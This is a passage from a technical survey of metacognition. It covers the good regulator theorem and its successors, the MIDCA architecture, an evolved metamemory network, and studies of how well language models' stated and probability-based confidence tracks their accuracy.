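Nelson and Narens relied on the 1970 theorem to justify the self-model and offered no argument of their own. They described the theorem as "a demonstration for the necessity of such an assumption" in a system that must move a dynamic process from a given state to a goal state. If they were right, good control is evidence of a model, and a machine that regulates its own answers well probably has one.

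The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They said that engineers could now model an airport's traffic, for instance, without fearing that the work was wasted, and that the brain must model its environment. People still cite the theorem this way. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, denies that the theorem bears on consciousness but grants that a regulator needs an internal model.

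### What the theorem proves

A system is in one of several states, S, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator takes one of several actions, R. The state and the action together determine the outcome, Z. The regulator may choose at random, so its behaviour is a set of probabilities P(R | S), one for each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

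H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. It works even for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it ignores whether the outcome is any good, so a thermostat that always holds a room at 350°F gets a perfect score of zero.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). The proof has two steps.

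1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Shifting probability towards it makes the two more unequal, which always lowers entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In any given state, then, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome.
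2. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random achieves nothing. Pick one and always use it. The entropy stays the same, and each state now has exactly one action.

The table below describes a room in three equally common kinds of weather. The entries are invented, but they reproduce the entropies of an example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

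| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Right | Too hot | Too hot |
| Do nothing | Too cold | Right | Too hot |
| Run the fan | Too cold | Right | Right |

Doing nothing every day makes the three outcomes equally likely, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. A better regulator runs the fan on hot days, does nothing on mild days, and on cold days tosses a coin between heating and doing nothing. The room is then right with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. The first step of the proof shows how to improve on this. Because "right" is already the more common outcome, the regulator should always heat on cold days, which reduces the entropy to zero.

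On mild days, doing nothing and running the fan both work. A regulator that chooses between them by coin toss is just as successful as one that always makes the same choice, but Conant and Ashby call it "unnecessarily complex". They acknowledge that such regulators are optimal without being models, so the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, although the paper's title claims it does.

### What "model" means here

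In the room example, the "model" is a list of rules: heat when it is cold, do nothing when it is mild, and run the fan when it is hot. The list does not simulate or predict the weather, and it does not change over time. Conant and Ashby call it a model because the system's state determines the regulator's action, as an original message determines its coded version.

Suppose a house has a cellar that stays at the right temperature in all weather, and the regulator can send everyone there. Always doing so holds the outcome constant. A constant action is mathematically still a function of the weather, so the regulator counts as a model under the theorem even though its action carries no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation* raises this objection and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that has little to do with models.

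Nelson and Narens applied the theorem to a mind that regulates itself, whereas Conant and Ashby had written about a brain and its environment. The theorem still applies, because S can be the state of anything, including a memory process. It implies that the simplest optimal meta level always does the same thing when the object level is in the same state, which is a form of control. The proof assumes monitoring, since the regulator sees S exactly, and it gives no reason to expect a self-model. The student who switches to imagery because she has estimated how fast she is learning does more than the theorem requires.

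The theorem also doesn't describe how a system moves from a given state to a goal state. Each day in the room is a separate problem. Conant and Ashby come closest to a dynamic model when they remark that if the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the best mapping will change with them, so the regulator needs "a time-varying model". But the theorem only compares the best mappings for successive periods. It doesn't show that any regulator revises its own mapping, and sometimes no revision is necessary. For example, the list for the room stays optimal however common cold days become.

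The citation therefore does not support the second principle. Nelson and Narens could still define a meta level as containing a model, but the theorem does not show that a system that controls well must contain one.

### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021), who writes about the theory of agents, calls the theorem's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model of an arbitrarily complicated system. He also objects that the theorem's regulator has perfect information, although Conant and Ashby began by describing one that might have to work from indirect evidence.

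Wentworth first gives the regulator only some evidence, X, about the state, and replaces low entropy with the highest expected payoff. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the posterior P(S | X), meaning the probability of each state given the evidence, and acted on that. But "as if" is still too weak, because a lookup table from evidence to action could behave identically. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows for imperfect knowledge, and for noise in the outcome.)

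Wentworth adds a delay so that the regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives X and stores some information, M. It later receives Y, which determines the problem it has to solve, and must then act on M and Y alone. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and stores as little as it can. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one problem would require different actions.

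Suppose a caretaker reads a barometer at night and leaves a note for whoever is on duty in the morning. One reading puts the chance of a cold day at 0.6 and another at 0.8. If the only decision is whether to heat the building, and heating is worthwhile above 0.5, the note "heat" works for both readings. But if the morning staff may also have to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worthwhile only above 0.7, the two readings need different notes. With enough possible decisions, every difference in the posterior, the chance of a cold day given the reading, matters to at least one of them. Two readings with the same posterior never need different notes, so the shortest adequate note corresponds exactly to the posterior.

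This comes much closer to what Nelson and Narens wanted, because M is a stored quantity that represents the state of the system, which could be another process in the same machine. A student's estimate of how well she knows a word would qualify as M if she might later use that estimate to decide whether to study, answer, bet or ask for help.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the original theorem aside for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. The same concern applies to Wentworth's repaired version, since training need not produce perfect decisions or minimal storage. Wentworth's regulator also forms M once and never has to revise it.

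### A controller that copies the disturbance

Control engineers have a better-founded result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to linear systems in which the controller must remove an error completely and keep doing so when the system's parameters change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to track or cancel.

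Suppose a room loses 10 units of heat a minute and the error is the loss minus the heat supplied. A heater that supplies four times the current error settles at an error of 2, because it then supplies 8. The error can never reach zero, because the heater would then supply nothing. A second heater adds half the current error to its output every minute. The error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and towards zero, and the output settles at 10. The heat supplied would also come to match the loss if the loss were 12, or if the heating element were a little weak.

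The second heater works because it copies how the heat loss behaves. The heat loss is constant, and the heater's output also stays constant when there is no error. To cancel a loss that rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency. The stored output changes as information comes in, unlike Conant and Ashby's list, which never changes. But the controller copies an outside disturbance and has no model of itself, and the rule it copies is fixed.

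### Agents that must contain a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from competence at many tasks. Their agent lives in a finite environment that it can observe fully, whose rules do not change, and in which it can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in order. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

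√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Longer plans require a more accurate model. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.105 when *n* is 51 to 0.053 when *n* is 201.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose an action has an unknown chance of opening a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 20 attempts, or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A capable agent picks the likelier one. If its choice switches when *k* is around 7, the action's chance of opening the door is roughly 7/20, or 0.35.

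Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which only has to get the next step right needs no such model. It can be optimal even if the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Deciding whether to answer a single question is arguably closer to this case than to carrying out a long plan. They caution that their main theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

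*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The extension requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

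Both papers are about models of the environment. If the agent's own answering process counted as part of that environment, its chance of answering correctly would be one of the probabilities, and an agent that made long plans around its own attempts would have to encode that chance. But the theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so a fixed estimate would be enough, and such an estimate fails the fifth condition.

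Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, include belief updating and require neither optimality nor simplicity. An observer chooses which combined states of agent and environment are acceptable, and looks for a set of these that the pair never leaves once inside it. The observer then interprets each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings.

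The beliefs that the theorem attributes to a regulator may be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state and qualifies as a good regulator, with a single belief that never changes. The theorem also covers a detective who eliminates suspects, whose beliefs change with the evidence, and Virgo and colleagues offer no way to filter out the trivial cases. They also stress that the model belongs partly to the observer, and that it is a model of the environment even when the agent is regulating its own internal state, such as its body temperature. An observer could draw the boundary inside a machine and treat the object level as the meta level's environment, but a meta level that never changed could still qualify as a good regulator, as the doorstop does.

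| Result | Main assumptions | What the model is of | Must it change with new information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Perfect information, lowest entropy, no needless randomness | The regulated system | No |
| Francis and Wonham | Linear system, exact control that survives small changes | Outside disturbances and targets | Its state must, but not its rule |
| Wentworth | Best decisions, least storage, many possible later problems | The regulated system | No, it forms once |
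| Richens and colleagues | Competence at long goals, fully visible and unchanging environment | The environment | No |
| Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic system that stays within acceptable states | The environment, as an observer interprets it | Yes, but the change may be trivial |

### What follows for a trained network

Suppose a network would get 70 of 100 questions right, and it answers exactly those 70 and declines the other 30. It could hardly regulate its answering better. Its decision to answer or decline is a function of whether its answer would be right, so it meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model.

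But if the network always gives the same answer to the same question, the question alone determines whether that answer is right. Training could have produced a rule that bases the decision directly on the question, such as declining to give the birthdays of obscure people. The rule would regulate perfectly without any information from the process that produces the answers. So good regulation alone is not evidence of monitoring, let alone of a self-model.

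One way to tell the difference is to change the network's ability while keeping the questions the same, for example by teaching it some of those birthdays without retraining the part that decides whether to answer. If that part follows a rule tied to the question, the network would keep declining, whereas a controller that uses information from the answering process could adjust, as the second heater does when its element weakens.

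Wentworth's argument suggests another test, varying the decision after the network has read the question. The experimenter might announce a penalty for errors, offer a search tool or ask for a bet. If a single internal quantity tracked the chance of success and guided all these choices, that would be good evidence that the network stores an estimate of that chance, especially if altering the quantity changed every choice in the expected direction. Finding a separate rule for each choice would be weaker evidence.

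A dynamic self-model also has to change during the task. If the steps of a long calculation start to go wrong, the network's estimate should fall before it reaches an answer. If the network forms an estimate when it reads the question and never revises it, that estimate could satisfy Wentworth's theorem but not Nelson and Narens's second principle from 1990.

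## Programs and small networks that fit the diagram

In their 1994 chapter, Nelson and Narens wrote that they knew of no learning program that contained a model of itself and of its own monitoring and control, but they saw no reason why researchers couldn't combine neural-network models with metacognitive processes. Programmers have since written a meta level by hand, and a simulation of evolution has produced something close to one in a network of about twenty neurons.

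### A program that records its own reasoning

Michael Cox's Meta-AQUA was the first of these programs. *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox, 1996) compares a program that reasons badly to a lawn mower that cuts badly. A loose wheel is easy to identify, but if the only symptom is ragged grass, someone has to work back to the cause, which may be the person pushing the mower. Faults in a reasoning program are even harder to diagnose, because often only its conclusion is visible. Cox therefore had the program record its reasoning explicitly, so that it could examine the record after a failure.

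Meta-AQUA reads simple stories generated by another program and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes three signs that Meta-AQUA's reasoning has failed. A contradiction occurs when events differ from what the program expected, an impasse when it tried to form an expectation but could not, and a surprise when it did not try to form one.

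When an explanation fails, Meta-AQUA passes a record of the preceding reasoning, called a trace, to a learning component, which searches a library of stock explanations of how reasoning goes wrong and fits one to the trace. Suppose someone calls a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The name may have been in memory, but filed under cues that the meeting did not supply. That explanation comes with the learning goal of filing the name under cues that the meeting did supply. The program then plans how to reach the goal and changes its background knowledge, which it will use on the next story.

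In 2011 Cox and colleagues admitted that Meta-AQUA had no explicit model of itself. It could not report which tasks it was good at, and it had no sense of confidence that might show whether it was nearing an answer. They credited Nelson and Narens with the division into two levels and outlined a new system around it, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, or MIDCA. *MIDCA*, by Cox and Oates, describes work in 2012 and 2013 to build Meta-AQUA into the new system. The meta level developed slowly. By 2019, according to *Anticipatory Thinking*, it could keep a trace and switch planning methods while running, and it could detect discrepancies but not yet explain them. *Computational Metacognition*, by Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), presents the first version that completes the loop.

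### The gardener that kills the wrong plants

MIDCA's object level repeats six phases: it perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks its goals, commits to new ones, plans and acts. The trace is an alternating sequence,

τ = ⟨s₀, α₁, s₁, α₂, s₂, …, αₙ, sₙ⟩,

in which each α is a mental action, such as planning, and each *s* is a snapshot of the object level. A snapshot has seven entries: the current goal, the list of goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies detected, any explanations found and the last action taken.

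The self-model consists of the possible snapshots, the possible mental actions and a function ω that gives the snapshot each action should produce. It supplies expectations about the program's own reasoning. For instance, if there is a goal before planning, there should be a plan afterwards.

The 2021 paper illustrates the loop with a gardening agent on a grid of 100 squares. The agent must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones, but its description of the spray action omits that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. It sprays an invasive plant and also kills the native plant next to it.

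1. The object level detects that a native plant is missing, looks for an explanation and finds none.
2. The meta level checks the trace. A discrepancy went into the explanation step, so an explanation should have come out. The failure is now one of reasoning as well as gardening.
3. The meta level retrieves a stock explanation that fits: the agent sprayed, nobody else was nearby, and its knowledge of spraying is incomplete.
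4. It turns the last of these causes into a goal, to learn how spraying works. An ordinary planner produces a plan with a single step, which is to run a learning algorithm.
5. The algorithm works from examples of failed plans and derives a rule, such as that spraying a square also affects the square to its north. MIDCA adds the rule to its description of spraying and returns to the next phase of the object level.

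If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the object level alone could have explained the dead plant, and the meta level would have detected no error.

Cox and colleagues compared this agent with a standard planner in two experiments of 2,000 random trials each. The learning agent achieved more of its goals in both, though its lead was smaller when native plants made up less of the garden. But the standard planner could neither learn nor reject harmful goals, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of metacognition. An agent that ran the same learning algorithm after every dead plant, without a trace or a meta level, might have done as well. The 2021 team consider deliberate learning metacognitive in itself, which they say makes comparing it with non-metacognitive learning problematic.

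### A network that declines when it has forgotten

In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) gave simulated networks a task that rewards knowing whether one remembers, and looked at what evolved, without designing a meta level themselves. The task is a version of a test that the psychologist Robert Hampton gave to monkeys.

A network first receives one of five patterns, each with a single 1 among five digits, such as 00001. It then receives 00000 for a varying number of steps. In two-thirds of trials it may decline the test for a reward of 0.3. If it takes the test, or has no option to decline, it receives all five patterns in random order and must pick the original one. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, so declining gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 0.3. While the network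 chooses whether to decline, its five pattern inputs are all set to 0.25, so they give no information about the pattern.

Each network has at most 16 neurons besides its seven inputs. Some are modulatory neurons, which control how fast other neurons' connections change. If *m* is the modulatory signal reaching a neuron, an incoming connection changes by

Δw = tanh(m) · η · (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D),

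where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the sending and receiving neurons and the other letters are constants that evolve. When *m* is zero, so is tanh(*m*), and the connection stays as it is.

Yamato and colleagues ran the simulation ten times, with 300 networks over 1,000 generations. One run produced the mechanism they were looking for. These are that run's results for the pattern 00001 after a delay of 40 steps.

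| Kind of test | Share of free choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | – | 36% |
| Taken by choice | 27% | 84% |
| Declined (had it answered anyway) | 73% | 18% |

The other four patterns gave similar figures. Each row holds the pattern and the delay constant, so neither can explain which tests the network declined. It must have used something about its own state. These figures give an average reward of about 0.44 when the network could choose, compared with 0.36 for always answering and 0.30 for always declining.

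If taking a test counts as a high judgment and declining as a low one, gamma is about 0.92. That looks far better than the human figures for feeling of knowing, but the tasks differ greatly, and the many ties in a two-level judgment may have inflated the value.

The mechanism depends on three modulatory neurons. While the network receives the pattern, two of them, md_0 and md_1, make the connections from the five pattern inputs to the third, md_2, change quickly. The signs of these connections record the digits. During the delay, the signals from md_0 and md_1 cancel out, which protects the record. Noise sometimes disrupts this cancellation, and the network starts to lose the record as the connections drift, usually towards their minimum of −10.

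At the choice, md_2 adds up its inputs. Suppose, with invented weights, that an intact pattern has one connection of +8 and four of −2, and that the signal announcing the choice adds 3. The total is 0.25 × (8 − 8) + 3 = 3. If every connection has sunk to −10, the total is 0.25 × (−50) + 3 = −9.5. A positive total means that a memory is present, and a negative total means that it is gone. When the total is negative, md_2 alters the connections to an output neuron that declines the test. In this example the total is the same whichever connection has the +8, so it indicates whether a memory is present but not which one.

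Behaviour alone would not have identified this mechanism. In an earlier simulation by the same group, some networks declined patterns that were hard to remember, regardless of their own state. Others responded to a general disturbance that happened to accompany forgetting. Both kinds passed the behavioural test, and the group had to examine their internal workings to tell them apart.

### The six conditions

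| Condition | MIDCA | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Met | Arguable: md_2 judges the memory but also helps choose the answer |
| Monitoring | Met, through the trace | Met, through the connections to md_2 |
| Control | Met: it can change goals, methods and knowledge | Met if the object level includes answering |
| Asymmetry | Met by design | Doubtful |
| Self-model that monitoring updates | Met, though its rules stay fixed | Met at the minimum: memory present or absent |
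| Both levels working at the same time | Met only loosely, because they take turns | Met |

Yamato and colleagues call the correspondence with Nelson and Narens "approximate". They identify the object level with the part that stores the pattern, and the meta level with md_2 and the connections it alters. The state of md_2 is the meta level's model. Control is hard to find in this mapping, because md_2 receives information from the stored pattern but acts only on the output neurons. The fit improves if the object level also includes the process of answering from memory, since md_2 can stop that process, much as the student in the examination leaves a blank.

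Asymmetry is harder to defend. The network stores the pattern in md_2's own incoming connections, which md_0 and md_1 change. This could be described as the object level controlling the meta level, or as the object level only determining what md_2 has to read. The network is too small and too interconnected for a sharp distinction between the two.

Yamato and colleagues also set a stricter standard than the 1990 framework does. They require a second-order representation, meaning that the network must store the result of checking its memory and act on what it stored. They describe an alternative network in which the result drives the decision directly, and they count this as metamemory only in a weaker sense. The six conditions don't clearly rule out the alternative, because a signal that tracks the state of the memory may itself be a minimal self-model. Yamato and colleagues are also not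 entirely consistent about where the representation is. When they argue that their own network meets the strict standard, they locate it in the connections that md_2 alters, but when they map the network onto the two levels, they locate it in md_2.

MIDCA's weakness is that its object level has to wait while its meta level runs. The meta level runs a complete cycle after each phase of the object level, so it can make changes before the task is over. Cox and colleagues leave run-time control of thinking for future research. A meta level can be designed to run alongside its object level, though. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) built a supervisor that decides what to adjust while a neural network continues training.

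MIDCA's self-model is also only partly dynamic. Each phase adds a snapshot to the trace, so the meta level always has a recent picture of the object level. But in the garden example, the function ω, which holds the expectations about how reasoning should go, doesn't change. The lesson about herbicide changes the agent's model of the world but doesn't improve its model of its own reasoning.

MIDCA meets the third condition because its meta level can switch to a different way of reasoning during the task. Keeping a trace would not have been enough. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how older designs relate to newer ones, argues that logs and evaluators in general are only raw material until a diagnosis can trigger such a switch.

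A separate meta level is optional. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, use the name "Nelson and Narens model" for designs that add metacognitive modules on top of cognition, such as MIDCA. They propose that the same machinery should reason about both the world and itself. In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe". Signals from its memory indicate that the word is uncommon but very familiar, so the agent infers that "tripe" was probably a previous answer and discards it. This design has monitoring and control without a separate module, which the 1994 chapter allows. The sixth condition would be harder to meet, since the agent switches between reasoning about the world and reasoning about itself. The proposal is a framework, and its three examples are illustrations rather than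 experiments.

### Easy to inspect, hard to generalise

An outsider can check most of these verdicts directly. MIDCA's developers have published its code, and the manual lists a command that prints the entire trace, which anyone can compare with the program's diagnosis and the operator it rewrote. Yamato and colleagues have published their code and data, so a reader can follow a negative signal from md_2 through to the decision to decline. They established this link by observing how activity and connections changed over time. They do not report forcing md_2 to the opposite sign to see whether the decision flips, which would be the most direct test of control and would take little computation in a network this small.

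MIDCA is this easy to follow because people wrote its parts. They chose the seven entries in a snapshot, the expectations and the library of explanations, so they had done much of the diagnosis before the agent sprayed anything. If a failure matched nothing in the library, the meta level would not find a cause to repair. Cox and colleagues report similar results in other settings, but acknowledge that the meta level handles one goal at a time and that its plans are very short. Because they built in the two levels, MIDCA is not evidence that a system would develop them by itself.

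The evolved network does provide some evidence of that, though the test conditions helped it. For the first 100 generations it faced only forced tests, and after that some trials showed it no pattern and gave full reward for declining. Even so, only one run in ten succeeded. The network evolved one bit of self-knowledge about a memory for five patterns. Its md_2 signals only whether there is something to recall, whereas the student learning *hirondelle* had an estimate of how well she knew the word and how fast she was learning it. Yamato and colleagues suggest that similar networks might evolve to make judgments of learning or to rate their confidence in an answer, but they did not test either.

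## Language models' reports of confidence

A language model can answer that Mars has two moons and add that it is 95 per cent sure. It might base that number on how easy the question looks, how plausible "two" looks as an answer, or something about the process that produced "two". The report counts as monitoring under the second condition only if it is based on information about that process. Even if the model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, that match doesn't show which kind of information it used.

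### Three ways to obtain an estimate

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. This is the simplest form of a first-order account, since the same probabilities determine both the answer and the confidence.

The method works badly for free-form answers, because a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem with a measure called P(True). The model first writes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true".

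A simpler way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, which it writes like any other text. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this explicit confidence and the probability-based measures implicit confidence. The two can differ. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that even leading models largely fail to put their internal uncertainty into words faithfully.

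Researchers can also bypass the model's output. They train a classifier, often called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it reads a question. The probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, and it may rely on information that the model itself never uses.

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, so the models were better at comparing options than at judging whether any was right.

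P(True) was poorly calibrated at first and usually stayed near 0.5. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that P(True) is about the world, because whether Mars has two moons, for example, is an external fact. They also noted that a model has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. A model computing P(True) therefore evaluates its own answer much as it would evaluate someone else's.

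They wanted an estimate about the model itself, so they trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output computed from the model's activations at the end of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. P(IK) is a prediction, like the feeling of knowing, while P(True) resembles retrospective confidence.

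To see whether P(IK) generalised, they trained the 52-billion-parameter model either on trivia alone or on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
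| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version was trained on the school maths problems. Discrimination carried over unevenly to new tasks, and calibration carried over less well. The version trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly all the story-completion items, whether or not the model could complete them. It was also mostly underconfident on the maths problems, whereas the version trained on four tasks was overconfident on them.

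*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit. Further training on questions from a hard multiple-choice set raised one measure of discrimination on that set, the area under the curve, from 0.57 to 0.72. Training on school maths raised it only to 0.59. More of the improvement would probably have carried over if the model had learned to monitor its answering in general.

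P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model gave 18 per cent for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78 per cent, although they had trained it only on questions without added context. For maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints meant for other problems lowered it. But anyone who saw the Wikipedia article would also expect a right answer, so that rise doesn't show that P(IK) drew on the model's own answering process.

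### Discrimination and calibration in newer models

Computer scientists usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 0.20.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) measured P(True) for three models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

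| Model | Calibration error (lower is better) | Area under the curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.861 |

Phi-3-mini has the best calibration of the three models, but its confidence does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen3-32B is slightly worse calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones far better.

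Calibration is also much easier to repair than discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing the log-odds of each option by 2.5 largely fixed this. With two options, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.71. The order stays the same, so discrimination doesn't change. Xiao and colleagues found something similar when they moved a predictor trained on MMLU to trivia questions. Its area was 0.896, but its calibration error was 0.105. Rescaling its estimates with the results from 5 per cent of the new data reduced the error to 0.031 without changing the area. A low calibration error may therefore show only that someone has rescaled the estimates.

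The method used to measure confidence also matters. Steyvers and Peters report that measures based on token probabilities tend to discriminate better than stated numbers, but not always. When Xiao and colleagues compared methods of judging Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU, P(True) and stated confidence discriminated almost equally well, with areas of 0.807 and 0.805. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.160 against 0.219 for P(True).

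Evidence on larger commercial models is thinner. One part of *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* scores how well confidence aligns with accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.921, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.913 and GPT-5.4 0.888. A single score like this does not separate discrimination from calibration. On the eight items about the limits of a model's knowledge, all 20 models in the study scored between 50 and 75 per cent.

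### What meta-d′ adds

The area under the curve has a weakness as a measure of metacognition, because it also depends on how well the system does the task. The first-order viewer of the moving dots, for example, has a single noisy reading. Signal detection theory measures the viewer's performance by d′, the distance between the average readings for left and right, in units of the noise. If the dots become clearer and d′ rises from 1 to 2, the viewer's accuracy rises from 69 to 84 per cent and the area for confidence rises from 0.66 to 0.80, even though the viewer's confidence makes perfect use of the evidence in both cases.

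Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal viewer of this kind would need in order to produce the observed relation between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually divide it by the actual d′:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

Suppose a system does the task with d′ = 2, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal observer's would with d′ = 1.5. Its M-ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so its confidence reflects only some of the information behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all of that information, and a ratio above 1 means that it reflects information the answers did not use.

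The correction can change which model looks best. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which the area and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders. They also compare M-ratios from two studies. Wang and colleagues used token probabilities from open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and obtained ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. Dai asked leading models to state their confidence as a number and obtained ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92. The studies used different models, so the comparison only suggests that stated numbers lose more information than token probabilities do. Dai did find one way they lose information. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the responses fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results.

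The method suits tasks with a restricted set of answers, so Wang and colleagues had to turn multiple-choice questions into two-way choices to use something like it. It also can't show that there is a second level. The ideal viewer has an M-ratio of exactly 1 using a single reading and no second process, so a first-order account predicts roughly the ratios near 1 that Wang and colleagues found.

### Whether another model can make the same prediction

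Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is in general. This could be tested by adapting the experiment with the Target, the Observer and the Judge. A second model that sees only the question would replace the Judge, and one that also sees the answer would replace the Observer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of identical design on different collections of text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. They compared the models' average P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. Model A's average was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right, and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model was therefore more confident about the questions that only it got right, though only by about six percentage points. The general difficulty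 of the questions doesn't explain this pattern.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an area of 0.863. Only B had an advantage in predicting itself, with an area of 0.872 for its own successes compared with A's 0.846.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on larger models in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, with and without access to the answer. These are the areas under the curve.

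| Whose success | Who predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers far more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's higher accuracy on MMLU (83.5 per cent against 78.3), which lets it recognise more wrong answers. They found much the same without any training. Gemma3-4B's judgments of its own answers had an area under the curve of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B's judgments of Gemma's answers had one of 0.822.

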